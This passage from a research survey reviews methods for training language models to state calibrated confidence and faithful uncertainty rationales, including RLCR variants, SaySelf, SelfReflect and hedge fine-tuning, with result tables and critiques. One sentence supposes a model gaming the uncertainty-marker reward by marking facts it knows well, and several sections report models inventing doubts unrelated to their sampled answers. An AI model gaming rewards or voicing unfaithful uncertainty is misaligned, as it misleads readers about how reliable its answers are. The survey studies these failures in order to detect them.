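The confidences were still useful for combining answers. When the researchers sampled several replies per question and weighted each reply's vote by its stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with an ordinary majority vote or with choosing the most confident reply.

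### Reinforcement learning on the confidence alone

Bani-Harouni and colleagues train only the model's stated confidence, using a logarithmic reward. In their formal description, the model generates its confidence from the question, its finished answer and any part of the confidence already written. This leaves no step for a rationale, so the method trains confidence without one.

Damani and colleagues tested an adaptation of this approach that includes an analysis. They trained their finished RLVR model further with a Brier reward, restricting the training to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, and ECE fell to 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right without learning which answers were right. Training a model to write an analysis under a proper scoring rule is evidently not enough to make its confidence useful.

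The researchers suggest that RLVR may have left the model with too little variety in its replies to learn from, or that training answers and confidence together helps both. The logarithmic rule is probably not an obstacle. When the researchers used it in place of the Brier penalty in full RLCR training, AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.68 and ECE was 0.07, both close to the standard version's scores, though accuracy fell to 59.5%.

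The researchers also tried rewarding the model for declining to answer. A right answer got 1, a wrong one got 0, and "I don't know" got 0.5. This teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When they then told the trained model to always answer and state a confidence, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61 and its ECE was 0.31.

### Confidence targets from sampled answers

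A single right-or-wrong result is a noisy signal, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong 30% of the time. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a target based on many samples, much as SaySelf does in its fine-tuning stage.

The researchers have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each question several times and compare the meanings of the answers. They use the similarities to calculate the von Neumann entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as the meanings diverge, up to about 2.3 for ten completely unrelated answers. To convert entropy into a probability of being wrong, they fit a curve using questions with known answers, a technique known as Platt scaling.

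The model then receives a question with a fixed answer, reasons about its uncertainty, and states the probability u that the answer is wrong. If the target from the samples is t, the reward is:

R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

If the target is 40%, stating 55% earns a reward of 0.85, and stating anything between 35% and 45% earns the maximum of 0.95. Unlike SaySelf's linear reward, this one doesn't push the model toward extreme confidence levels, because the target is itself a probability.

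| Method | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward, with reasoning | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Sample-based target, with reasoning | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The trivia questions came from the same two datasets as the training questions, and the maths problems came from GSM8K, which was not used in training. In both domains, the sample-based target gave a much lower ECE than the Brier reward and almost the same AUROC. The two rewards therefore taught the model to rank answers about equally well, but the results differed in how high the stated probabilities were overall. The very low ECE on maths comes from one dataset and could be partly luck, like RLVR's low ECE on CommonsenseQA.

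The Brier row also shows that training only the confidence, with the answers fixed, can work well. Its AUROC of 0.834 is far above the 0.53 in Damani and colleagues' similar experiment. The two experiments used different questions, but this one also started from an ordinary assistant model rather than one trained with RLVR. This fits the suggestion that RLVR had made it harder for their model to learn confidence.

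Jenane and colleagues reward only the stated confidence, not the reasoning before it, and they trained no version without reasoning. They did compare the untrained model with and without reasoning, and they reported the AUROC figures missing from the RLCR test. Reasoning raised AUROC by 0.14 on trivia and by 0.08 on maths, so it can help a model judge its answers before any confidence training. It is unknown whether reasoning helps as much after such training.

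As with SaySelf's labels, the target belongs to the question, so a right and a wrong answer to it get the same one.

### Rewards for matching the model's own uncertainty

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model mainly for faithfulness instead of factual calibration. The model writes a confidence after every sentence, and the main reward depends on how well each confidence matches the agreement among the model's sampled replies. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, factual calibration and format.

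They add a further step, which they call metacognitive feedback. After writing a reply, the model estimates what share of its sentence confidences are faithful. Suppose a reply has four sentences, and only two of the confidences are close enough to the sampled agreement. The true share is 0.5. If the model estimates 0.9, its self-judgment score is:

Z = 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.84

For replies with above-average faithfulness, the method then multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. The multiplier is 1.84 in this example and would be 2 for a perfect estimate. Even a bad self-judgment changes it little, so in many cases the main effect may be to nearly double the weight of faithful replies, whether or not the model judged them well. A control with a fixed multiplier of about 2 would separate the effect of this extra weight from that of the self-judgment.

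Liu and colleagues report that the method improves results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, keeps accuracy steady, and works across ten tasks after training on a single dataset. After the model answers, a separate language model rewrites the reply, turning each confidence number into a suitable hedge. In a human evaluation of qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, readers preferred these hedges to the strongest baseline's in 96% of comparisons on average.

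In this design, the confidence number comes first, so the words can't improve it. The trained model writes no rationale, so the method can't test what a rationale adds. The reward does account for one kind of faithfulness, based on how strongly the samples agree with each sentence. But the model gets no reward for naming the alternatives in those samples, so it can write "probably Paris" without mentioning Marseille or Toulouse.

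### A second confidence, for the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by asking the model for two confidence scores, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. The prompt still requests an analysis. If the answer is right, the reward subtracts 0.4 times the squared gap between the two scores. If the answer is wrong, the reward subtracts 0.15 times the square of the reasoning score. The aim is to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

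However, the reward doesn't check the reasoning itself, because both penalties depend only on whether the answer is right and on the two stated confidences. The penalties also make the scoring rule slightly improper, meaning that stating the true probability doesn't always earn the highest average reward. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the highest average reward comes from stating about 47% for the answer and 34% for the reasoning. The training therefore encourages mild underconfidence, which may be useful on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident.

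Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on six maths datasets and six others. Compared with their own run of RLCR, their method lowered ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 on maths and from 0.20 to 0.16 on the other datasets, with accuracy one to two points higher. AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.58 to 0.60 on maths and staying at 0.54 on the others. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose more, from 0.76 to 0.83 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.69 on the others.

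A control experiment on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that most of RL-ARC's improvement comes from the general level of confidence. The researchers randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidences among its answers. ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 on maths and from 0.16 to 0.19 elsewhere, which is still slightly better than unshuffled RLCR. Lee and Lee emphasize that unshuffled RL-ARC does better, but since the shuffled version also beats RLCR, RL-ARC's lower ECE is only weak evidence that it judges individual answers better.

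In their ablation, using only the penalty for wrong answers gave the lowest ECE outside maths, 0.15. That is similarly odd, because this version of the reward doesn't link the two confidences and so gives the model no direct reason to change its confidence in the answer. A low reasoning confidence may lead the model to write a lower answer confidence as well, or the result could be ordinary variation between training runs.

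Lee and Lee also reran RLCR independently, training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. In that domain, RLCR's ECE was 0.07 and its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 in the original paper. They sampled 8 replies per question instead of 32, among other differences. ECE stayed fairly low, but the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones seems more sensitive to the training setup. Neither the rerun nor RL-ARC includes a version trained without the analysis.

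### Learning from written critiques

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on text about confidence and compare this with training on numbers alone. They ask a model 2,000 questions and record its answers and stated confidences. GPT-4o then compares the model's reasoning with a reference solution and writes a critique of the confidence. For example, a model wrongly answered "no" to whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would, and stated a confidence of 50%. GPT-4o's critique identified the error in the conclusion and the doubt expressed in the reasoning, and suggested about 20%. The researchers then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write such critiques when given the question, its own answer and its stated confidence.

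Two controls use confidence numbers without critiques. One trains the model to state 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones, and the other uses 80% and 20%. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on StrategyQA and on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy, StrategyQA | ECE, StrategyQA | AUROC, StrategyQA | Accuracy, MATH-Perturb | ECE, MATH-Perturb | AUROC, MATH-Perturb |
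|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 0.226 | 0.612 | 37.8% | 0.609 | 0.571 |
| Numbers, 0% or 100% | 66.4% | 0.216 | 0.616 | 41.3% | 0.617 | 0.558 |
| Numbers, 20% or 80% | 66.4% | 0.193 | 0.629 | 38.7% | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| Critiques | 69.0% | 0.179 | 0.644 | 40.0% | 0.588 | 0.593 |

Critiques did best on ECE and AUROC in both datasets, but the margins are small. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of only about 230 questions each, and at that size the sampling error of an AUROC is around 0.04. The AUROC gains over the next best result, 0.015 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on MATH-Perturb, could easily be chance. Accuracy on StrategyQA also rose by 2.6 points over the number-only controls, which by itself would lower the ECE of an overconfident model. On ComparisonQA, a larger set of multiple-choice factual questions, the critiques and the numbers gave practically identical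 results.

Besides lacking text, the controls also differ from the critiques in how they set the confidence. GPT-4o can suggest any confidence, given the reasoning and the reference solution, whereas each control allows only two values. Zong and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the text by training a model on GPT-4o's suggested numbers without the explanations.

They also claim that a student model trained on critiques can surpass GPT-4o's own calibration on complex reasoning. Their results with a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen-7B show that this depends heavily on the measure. When the models stated their uncertainty about the MATH-Perturb questions, the student had a better ECE than GPT-4o (0.405 versus 0.521) but a much worse AUROC (0.457, which is worse than guessing, versus 0.695). GPT-4o's stated uncertainty would therefore be much more useful for deciding which answers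 to check.

Self-critique without training was less successful. When the researchers asked several models to criticize and revise their own confidence up to five times, average calibration improved slightly on maths but got worse on factual questions, where ECE rose and AUROC fell. On factual questions, a model may have no solution steps to check, so another round of reflection adds little new evidence.

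### Rewarding a word of doubt

A second experiment in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* attaches a reward to an expression of doubt itself. The prompt tells the model to write a special marker meaning "uncertain" whenever it is unsure of a fact during its reasoning. The rewards are:

| Final answer | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If a reply has probability p of being correct, its average reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. If the marker doesn't change the answer, using it raises the average reward when p is below about 57%. An additional penalty for using the marker more than twice discourages the model from repeating it throughout every reply.

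Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from better formatting, because the share of replies with a properly formatted final answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. The trained model placed its first markers throughout the reasoning instead of collecting them at the end, so a system could stop to search for evidence before the model commits to an answer.

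The marker shows roughly where a doubt arose but doesn't explain it, and the reward checks only the final answer. A model could earn the same reward by placing the marker beside a fact it knows well, as long as the final answer was wrong.

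## Comparing rationales with the model's sampled answers

Anyone who can run a model can check its rationales by sampling more answers to each question and comparing them with the stated doubts. Xu and colleagues did this for SaySelf, using GPT-4 to rate the rationales, and most of the ratings were high. Kirchhof and colleagues got a much more negative result with their own measure, SelfReflect. The models they tested, including one they had fine-tuned on summaries of its own answers, couldn't describe their answer distributions without sampling first. The two groups used different training, models and scoring methods, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

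### GPT-4's ratings of SaySelf

Xu and colleagues evaluated SaySelf and the methods in their main comparison on 100 questions per dataset. For each question, they sampled and clustered replies much as they had for the training data, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how well the rationale expressed the uncertainty in those replies. The other methods' models hadn't learned to write rationales, so the researchers prompted them to give reasons for the confidence they had stated.

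| Test set | SaySelf | Range of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8.3 | 5.1 to 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.6 | 6.1 to 7.8 |
| StrategyQA | 5.5 | 4.2 to 8.1 |
| FEVER | 7.8 | 5.6 to 7.6 |
| HaluEval | 8.5 | 5.9 to 8.0 |
| ParaRel | 7.4 | 5.2 to 7.2 |

SaySelf beats the next-best method by 1.6 points on HotpotQA and 0.8 on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 on FEVER, HaluEval and ParaRel. If individual ratings vary by about 2 points, chance would often produce a gap of 0.3 between two averages of 100 ratings, so some of the small leads may not reflect a real difference.

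SaySelf came fourth out of six on StrategyQA. Xu and colleagues point out that the dataset's questions are true/false, so there are usually only one or two clusters to compare and the ratings vary a lot. This may partly explain the ranking, but a model trained on sample agreement, without rationales, averaged 8.1 on the same dataset.

The comparison also favours SaySelf because the rating measures whether a rationale lists rival answers, which SaySelf has learned to do. A model that has to justify a confidence of 8 out of 10 will tend to list evidence for its answer instead. Some of SaySelf's lead therefore reflects only the kind of text it learned to write.

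GPT-4 also wrote the rationales that SaySelf learned to imitate, and its writing and judging prompts both include the "Sky High" rationale as an example. In the judging prompt, that rationale gets a 9, with a comment that praises its clarity and logic but doesn't address whether the actresses and their weights match the samples. A rationale in the same style could therefore get a high rating even if it named the wrong rival answers. Xu and colleagues could have tested for this by replacing one real rival in each rationale with an invented one and checking whether the rating fell.

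The choice of questions matters even more. Xu and colleagues gave priority to questions whose replies formed several clusters, so there was real disagreement to describe. A model that invents doubts about everything would look fairly good on such questions. Its failures would show up on questions it answers the same way every time, which this test mostly left out.

To check GPT-4's ratings, two PhD students rated 200 cases using the same instructions. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with GPT-4's, where 1 would mean both ranked the cases in the same order. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't rating at random, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 or the students would notice one missing alternative. A high correlation is easy to reach when some rationales are clearly good and others clearly bad. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the two students agreed with each other.

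They didn't rate the version of SaySelf without reinforcement learning (RL) either, so these ratings can't show whether RL changed how faithful the rationales were.

### How SelfReflect works

SelfReflect scores a summary by how well it can stand in for the samples. A summary here is a reply that names the possible answers and how likely each one is, so it does the same job as an answer plus a rationale. Let A be a set of sampled answers, S the summary and B one more answer from the same model. Kirchhof and colleagues call the summary ideal if it predicts the next answer exactly as well as the samples do:

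p(B | S) = p(B | A)

Comparing probabilities for whole answers is difficult, so they prove that, under mild conditions, this equation holds exactly when the summary and the samples give the same prediction for every hidden word in B. The test has six steps:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and 50 fresh ones for testing.
2. Hide one word in a fresh answer.
3. Give a second model the question, the summary and the answer with the gap, and record the probability it assigns to each possible word.
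4. Do the same with the 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
5. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and halve the total. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
6. Repeat for every word except very common ones such as "the", for every fresh answer and for 1,000 questions, then take the average.

Lower scores are better. The second model, which predicts the words, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

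Suppose a model answers Paris 75% of the time, Marseille 15% and Toulouse 10%, and a fresh answer reads "The main city of France is Marseille." With the last word hidden, the predictions might look like this:

| Text shown to the second model | Paris | Marseille | Toulouse | Lyon | Distance from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sampled answers | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | |
| "It is Paris" | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
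| "Probably Paris, possibly Marseille or Toulouse" | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "75% Paris, 25% Lyon" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The summary that names Lyon gets the worst distance, although a reward based only on confidence would find nothing wrong with it.

The summary hardly affects how easy the other words in the sentence are to guess. Any text about the question makes "France" easy to guess, so the distance for that word is close to zero. If "main", "city" and "France" all have a distance of zero, the average for "It is Paris" falls from 0.22 to 0.055. This is why SelfReflect scores are small, and why a good and a bad summary may differ by only 0.02 or 0.03.

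The real calculation also flattens the predictions before comparing them, so two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% would become about 61% and 39%. Without this flattening, the second model would often put nearly all its probability on one word and almost none on an equally good synonym.

Kirchhof and colleagues give a real example in which the question is who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Of seven sampled answers, four name Wilhelm Röntgen (correct), two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel. All SelfReflect scores from here on are multiplied by 1,000.

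| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Becquerel | 84 |
| The same, adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays | 78 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Röntgen | 92 |

Adding the missing laureates or a detail that some of the answers mention improves the score. Putting the wrong person first worsens it, but the summary that leads with Becquerel still scores better than the one that names only Röntgen. That ranking makes sense for a measure of information about all the answers, but a reader who takes only the first name would prefer the Röntgen summary because it gives them the right laureate.

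### Can judge models detect a missing alternative?

The researchers tested SelfReflect on pairs of summaries in which one was known to be better. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write complete summaries of a model's sampled answers, then make worse versions. Some versions changed key facts. Others, which they call almost-good, stayed true to the samples but left out alternatives or details. The researchers counted how often each measure gave the better summary the better score.

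One of the competing measures used a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a rating prompt based on the one from Xu and colleagues. This model is much weaker than GPT-4. It rated each of the two summaries from 0 to 10 without access to the other.

| Better summary | Worse summary | Judge model correct | SelfReflect correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | key facts changed | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| complete | almost-good | 47.3% | 93.2% |
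| alternatives with likelihoods in words | most common answer only | 19.4% | 85.3% |
| alternatives with likelihoods in words | same alternatives, no likelihoods | 34.6% | 72.8% |
| alternatives with percentages | same alternatives, no likelihoods | 35.1% | 80.1% |

(The first version of the paper, which tested this on a single dataset, gave 47.9% and 94.2% for complete against almost-good summaries.)

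The judge model detected false statements but not omissions. Ties may explain part of this, since two summaries can easily get the same whole-number rating. If ties count as failures, the 19.4% doesn't mean that the judge rated the less informative summary higher in the other 80.6% of pairs. The prompt may have contributed too, because it includes an example summary that leaves out Lorentz and Zeeman but is rated 8 out of 10.

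The researchers didn't run this test with GPT-4, so these results don't show that GPT-4's ratings of SaySelf were wrong. A stronger model might notice more omissions. But SelfReflect used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge to predict its hidden words, so its advantage came from the task, not a better model. The judge did well when the comparison was more explicit. On individual multiple-choice questions whose summaries gave a percentage for each option, its ratings tracked the true error slightly better than SelfReflect did, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.65.

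Human raters agreed with SelfReflect more than with the judge. Kirchhof and colleagues showed raters a question, ten sampled answers and two summaries, and asked which summary was better. The study used 200 trivia questions, and five people rated each pair of summaries. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Raters agreed with each other at 0.72. Agreement with the majority was 0.69 for SelfReflect and 0.52 for the judge.

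Most of the judge's agreement with people came from pairs with an obviously bad summary. On pairs that compared a complete summary with the model's single most likely answer, the judge's agreement with people was −0.06, compared with 0.49 for SelfReflect. People's agreement with each other was only 0.44 on those pairs, so it isn't always clear which summary is better. In the SaySelf study, the correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4 and the students could likewise come mostly from easy cases.

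### What a good score can hide

The almost-good summaries were always shortened versions of the complete ones, so a measure that preferred longer text would have done well on that comparison. SelfReflect does not penalize length. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that pasting all 50 sampled answers into one reply would probably get the best score, although no reader would want it. They recommend reporting length alongside the score.

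However, a summary doesn't score well just because it is long. Of the methods tested, the one with the longest summaries on average (303 characters) scored worst on most models. Long lists of wrong alternatives make the right ones harder to predict. But a model trained with SelfReflect as a reward might still learn to increase its reward by listing more and more of its real answers.

Even excellent summaries score well above zero on SelfReflect, so a score of 90 can be judged only against the scores of other summaries of the same model's answers. Scores are also noisy on single questions, so the researchers recommend averaging over 1,000 questions. With the full settings, that takes 67 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, or about four seconds per question. Using ten samples and ten test answers per question reduces this to about one second per question.

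SelfReflect has two further limits that matter particularly for rationales. It measures whether a summary is faithful to the model's answers, not whether they are true. If a model gives the same false answer every time, a summary that states it with full confidence gets an excellent score. SelfReflect also cannot check the reasons given for a doubt. The "Sky High" rationale attributes the model's confusion to an actress's voice roles. That explanation helps predict further answers only if they also mention voice acting, so its effect on the score has little to do with whether it is correct.

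### Models can summarize samples but not predict them

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 chat models and four reasoning models on 3,000 factual questions. The baseline was the greedy answer, which a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. They compared it with asking the model to summarize all possible answers, asking it to reason about the possibilities first and then summarize, and giving it 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers to summarize.

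| Model | Greedy answer | Prompted summary | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | | 104 | 89 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | | 96 | 85 |

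On all of these models, summaries of 20 samples were better than the greedy answer, while summaries written without samples were no better and often worse. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model summarized its samples about as well as people did by hand, even though the gains look small. The model scored 88 and the people scored 90 on the same questions.

The greedy answer is also a hard baseline to beat. On 50% of the questions, the 72-billion-parameter model gave the same answer every time, so its greedy answer was already a perfect summary of its sampled answers.

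Some of the smallest models were exceptions. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters gained nothing from sampling, and it scored slightly better when it reasoned first (94 instead of 96). The other two reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, also did badly, scoring 105 and 108 against a baseline of 96. But those two results provide little evidence about self-knowledge, because the researchers couldn't turn off the models' reasoning to sample short answers and had them describe samples from a related model instead. All 20 models had open weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so current frontier models may do better.

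To find out what was going wrong, the researchers looked at the summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning. They used Gemini to classify whether the sampled answers agreed and whether each summary named one answer or several.

| | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples disagree | 7% | 39% |

The summary named several answers in 85% of cases where the samples disagreed, but also in two thirds of cases (36 out of 54) where they agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues call the number of answers in the summary nearly independent of whether the samples agreed. This slightly overstates the result, although there was no relationship on SimpleQA, the hardest dataset.

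The most common error was therefore to invent doubt that the answers didn't show. Asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, the model answered 1988 in all ten of the samples shown. Its summary gave 1988 as the most likely year but included a date as early as 1986 as a "less well-documented" possibility. A reader would take this for an honest qualification. The error would rarely come up on a test like SaySelf's, made up mostly of questions whose sampled answers form several clusters.

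The summary could also misstate the model's answers when the model really was uncertain. The model gave ten different dates for the founding of Valdivia, a town in Colombia, ranging from 1616 to 1886. Its summary offered two dates in 1679, a year that appears in none of the ten.

Unfaithful summaries can still be useful, because an answer that the model would never have given may be the right one. An automatic judge found the true answer in 71.3% of the greedy answers, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning, and 76.0% of the summaries based on samples. But the summaries written after reasoning were about two and a half times as long as the greedy answers, which gave them more chances to include the true answer. Unfaithful summaries would mislead readers who want to know which answers the model is uncertain between.

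### Fine-tuning on summaries, and how close it comes to SaySelf

Kirchhof and colleagues next tried to teach a model this skill. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, with its reasoning turned off, on 10,000 summaries based on samples, so that it would write such summaries directly from the question. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), with these summaries as the preferred replies and greedy answers as the rejected ones. They ran the experiment once with training questions from Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) and once with questions from TriviaQA.

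| Training | Trained on Natural Questions: training questions | New Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA: training questions | New TriviaQA questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| SFT, 5 passes over the data | 90 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| SFT, 20 passes | 87 | 93 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 94 |
| DPO, 5 passes | 95 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 94 |

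With more passes over the training data, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) kept improving scores on the training questions but not on new ones, which usually indicates memorization. The model had learned the style and what to write about particular questions, but not a general way to describe its own answers. DPO alone didn't help, and adding it after SFT never beat SFT alone.

One result is a little more encouraging than the researchers' summary suggests. After five training passes, the score on new questions from Natural Questions improved from 94 to 92 (lower is better), whichever dataset the model had trained on. Sampling and summarizing typically gains five to eight points on that dataset, so this would be about a third of the effect. But the gain mostly disappeared with more training, and TriviaQA showed no gain.

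Like SaySelf's fine-tuning stage, this experiment centers on turning many samples into text and training the model to write that text in one pass, but most of the details differ.

| | SaySelf | Kirchhof and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Mistral-7B | Qwen 3 8B |
| Training questions | up to 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Who writes the text | GPT-4, with the correct answer marked | a language model summarizing sampled answers |
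| What the model learns to write | correct answer with reasoning, rationale, confidence | one summary of all the answers |
| Questions left out | those with no correct sample | none mentioned |
| Further training | RL on correctness and confidence | DPO in some versions |
| Score for the text | GPT-4 ratings | SelfReflect |

Some of these differences favour SaySelf. It used up to nine times as many questions, which makes memorizing them harder, and its model reasons in writing before the rationale, where it may mention some of the rival answers. Other differences count against it, because GPT-4 saw which answer was correct and SaySelf's RL stage doesn't reward naming the right rivals. The failure with Qwen 3 is therefore a reason to doubt that SaySelf's rationales are faithful on new questions, but it didn't test those rationales.

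A direct test would be easy to run, because both groups have published their code. Someone could treat SaySelf's answer and rationale as a summary, score it with SelfReflect, and compare the score with those for the answer alone and for a summary of fresh samples. If the rationale didn't improve on the answer alone, GPT-4 probably rated the rationales highly for their style. The test should include questions on which the model always gives the same answer, since invented doubts would be visible there.

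### Why hedges may be easier to learn than names

Fine-tuning has worked better for the simpler task of hedging one answer to the right degree. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) do this with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which they describe in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. For each of 5,654 questions about lesser-known facts, they sample ten replies from the model. They measure each reply's confidence as the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, then add the matching hedge from a fixed list of nine. A reply with 75% confidence gets "quite likely", and one with 15% gets "almost impossible". They then fine-tune the model on all ten hedged replies.

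Including all ten keeps the answers as varied as before. A model that answered Paris 75% of the time and Marseille 15% should still do so, but add "quite likely" to Paris and "almost impossible" to Marseille. The method needs no answer key, because it aims to teach the model only how to express its uncertainty.

To score a reply, the researchers convert its hedge back into a number, find the gap between that number and the measured confidence, and subtract the gap from 1. If "quite likely" counts as 0.75 and the confidence is 0.65, the score is 0.90. They average the scores within ten confidence bands and then across the bands, so that the many confident answers don't dominate. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

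| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, hedge woven into the answer | Trained, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The gains carried over to new datasets. The 13-billion-parameter model with woven-in hedges scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, almost as high as its score on the kind of question it was trained on. Across the three datasets, training lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter models by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

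These scores also depend on a judge model, GPT-5, but its tasks are narrower than rating a whole rationale. It judges how certain a statement sounds and whether two answers contradict each other. Eikema and colleagues checked 100 examples of each task by hand. GPT-5's certainty levels had a rank correlation of 0.92 with theirs, and its judgments about contradictions were correct 92% of the time. These judgments are easier to check than an overall score out of 10 and less likely to be influenced by style.

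A faithful hedge can still give the reader little useful information. One trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. A reader can infer from this that the name is doubtful, but not which other names to check.

Both experiments fine-tuned models on text made from sampled answers, but only the hedges transferred clearly to new questions. One likely reason is that a hedge depends on a single quantity, roughly how settled the answer is, which models already seem to represent internally. If training connects that quantity to nine phrases, the connection works for any question. Rival answers differ from one question to the next, so learning to name Toulouse as a rival to Paris doesn't help a model name Becquerel as a rival to Röntgen.

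The training data reinforces this difference. Ten replies to each of 5,654 questions make about 56,500 examples, so each of the nine hedges appears more than 6,000 times on average. In the summaries, a particular rival answer may appear only once or twice, and the model can reproduce it most easily by memorizing it.

Another possible reason is that a model can find competing answers only by starting to answer. Once it has written "Paris", every later word depends on that choice, and the probability it had given "Marseille" may be hard to recover. Sampling avoids this problem because each sample starts the answer again.

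The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A model that writes "likely" instead of "quite likely" loses only about a tenth of a point, while a model that names Lyon instead of Marseille gets no partial credit. The hedging experiment used different models and more training examples, so the difference in task may not be the only cause of the gap.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model to give only its second most common answer, with no hedges or summary, and test it on new questions. They could run one version with multiple-choice questions, which list the alternatives, and another with open questions. If the model succeeded only on multiple choice, the difficulty would be recalling the alternatives. If it failed on both, it would lack access even to the ranking of its own answers. If it succeeded on both, the failure with Qwen 3 probably came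 from too little data or from the format of the summaries.

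## Tests of whether the reasons drive the confidence

A rationale can match a model's sampled answers perfectly and still have no effect on the confidence that follows it. Measures such as SelfReflect can't detect this, because they only compare texts. Even a strong correlation between doubtful rationales and low confidence wouldn't show that the rationales affect the confidence, since both may have the same cause. For example, a model that has just answered "Marseille" may already represent that answer internally as uncertain. This internal state could lead it to write a doubtful rationale and, separately, a confidence of 30%. If the same thing happened on every question, the rationales and confidences would always agree, even though deleting a rationale wouldn't change the confidence.

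Editing the rationale and letting the model continue from there can show whether the reasons drive the confidence. Language models process text from left to right, so the edit can't alter anything the model computed before the rationale began. If the stated confidence changes by more than its usual random variation, the edit caused the change.

### Four ways to edit a rationale

| Edit | If the confidence stays the same | If the confidence changes |
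|---|---|---|
| Delete the rationale | The model can get the number from the rest of its reply | It uses the content or the extra computing steps, or the gap confuses it |
| Cut it short | The missing part adds nothing | The missing part matters, for its content or its length |
| Swap in a rationale from another question | The model ignores the rationale | It follows the doubt in the new text, or the mismatch confuses it |
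| Reverse the meaning | The model ignores what the rationale means | If the change is in the implied direction, the meaning affects the number |

Deleting the rationale removes both its content and the computing steps it provides, so the test needs a control, such as neutral text of the same length. Swapping in a rationale from another question needs a control for the mismatch between rationale and question. Suppose a model states 90% for an answer. Its confidence drops to 60% when it is given a rationale from a question on which it had stated 30%, and to 80% when it is given one from a different question on which it had also stated 90%. The mismatch alone lowers confidence by 10 points, so the doubts in the first rationale account for the other 20. Reversing a reason is the most direct test of meaning, because changing "Marseille is plausible" to "Marseille is not plausible" keeps the topic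 and nearly all the words.

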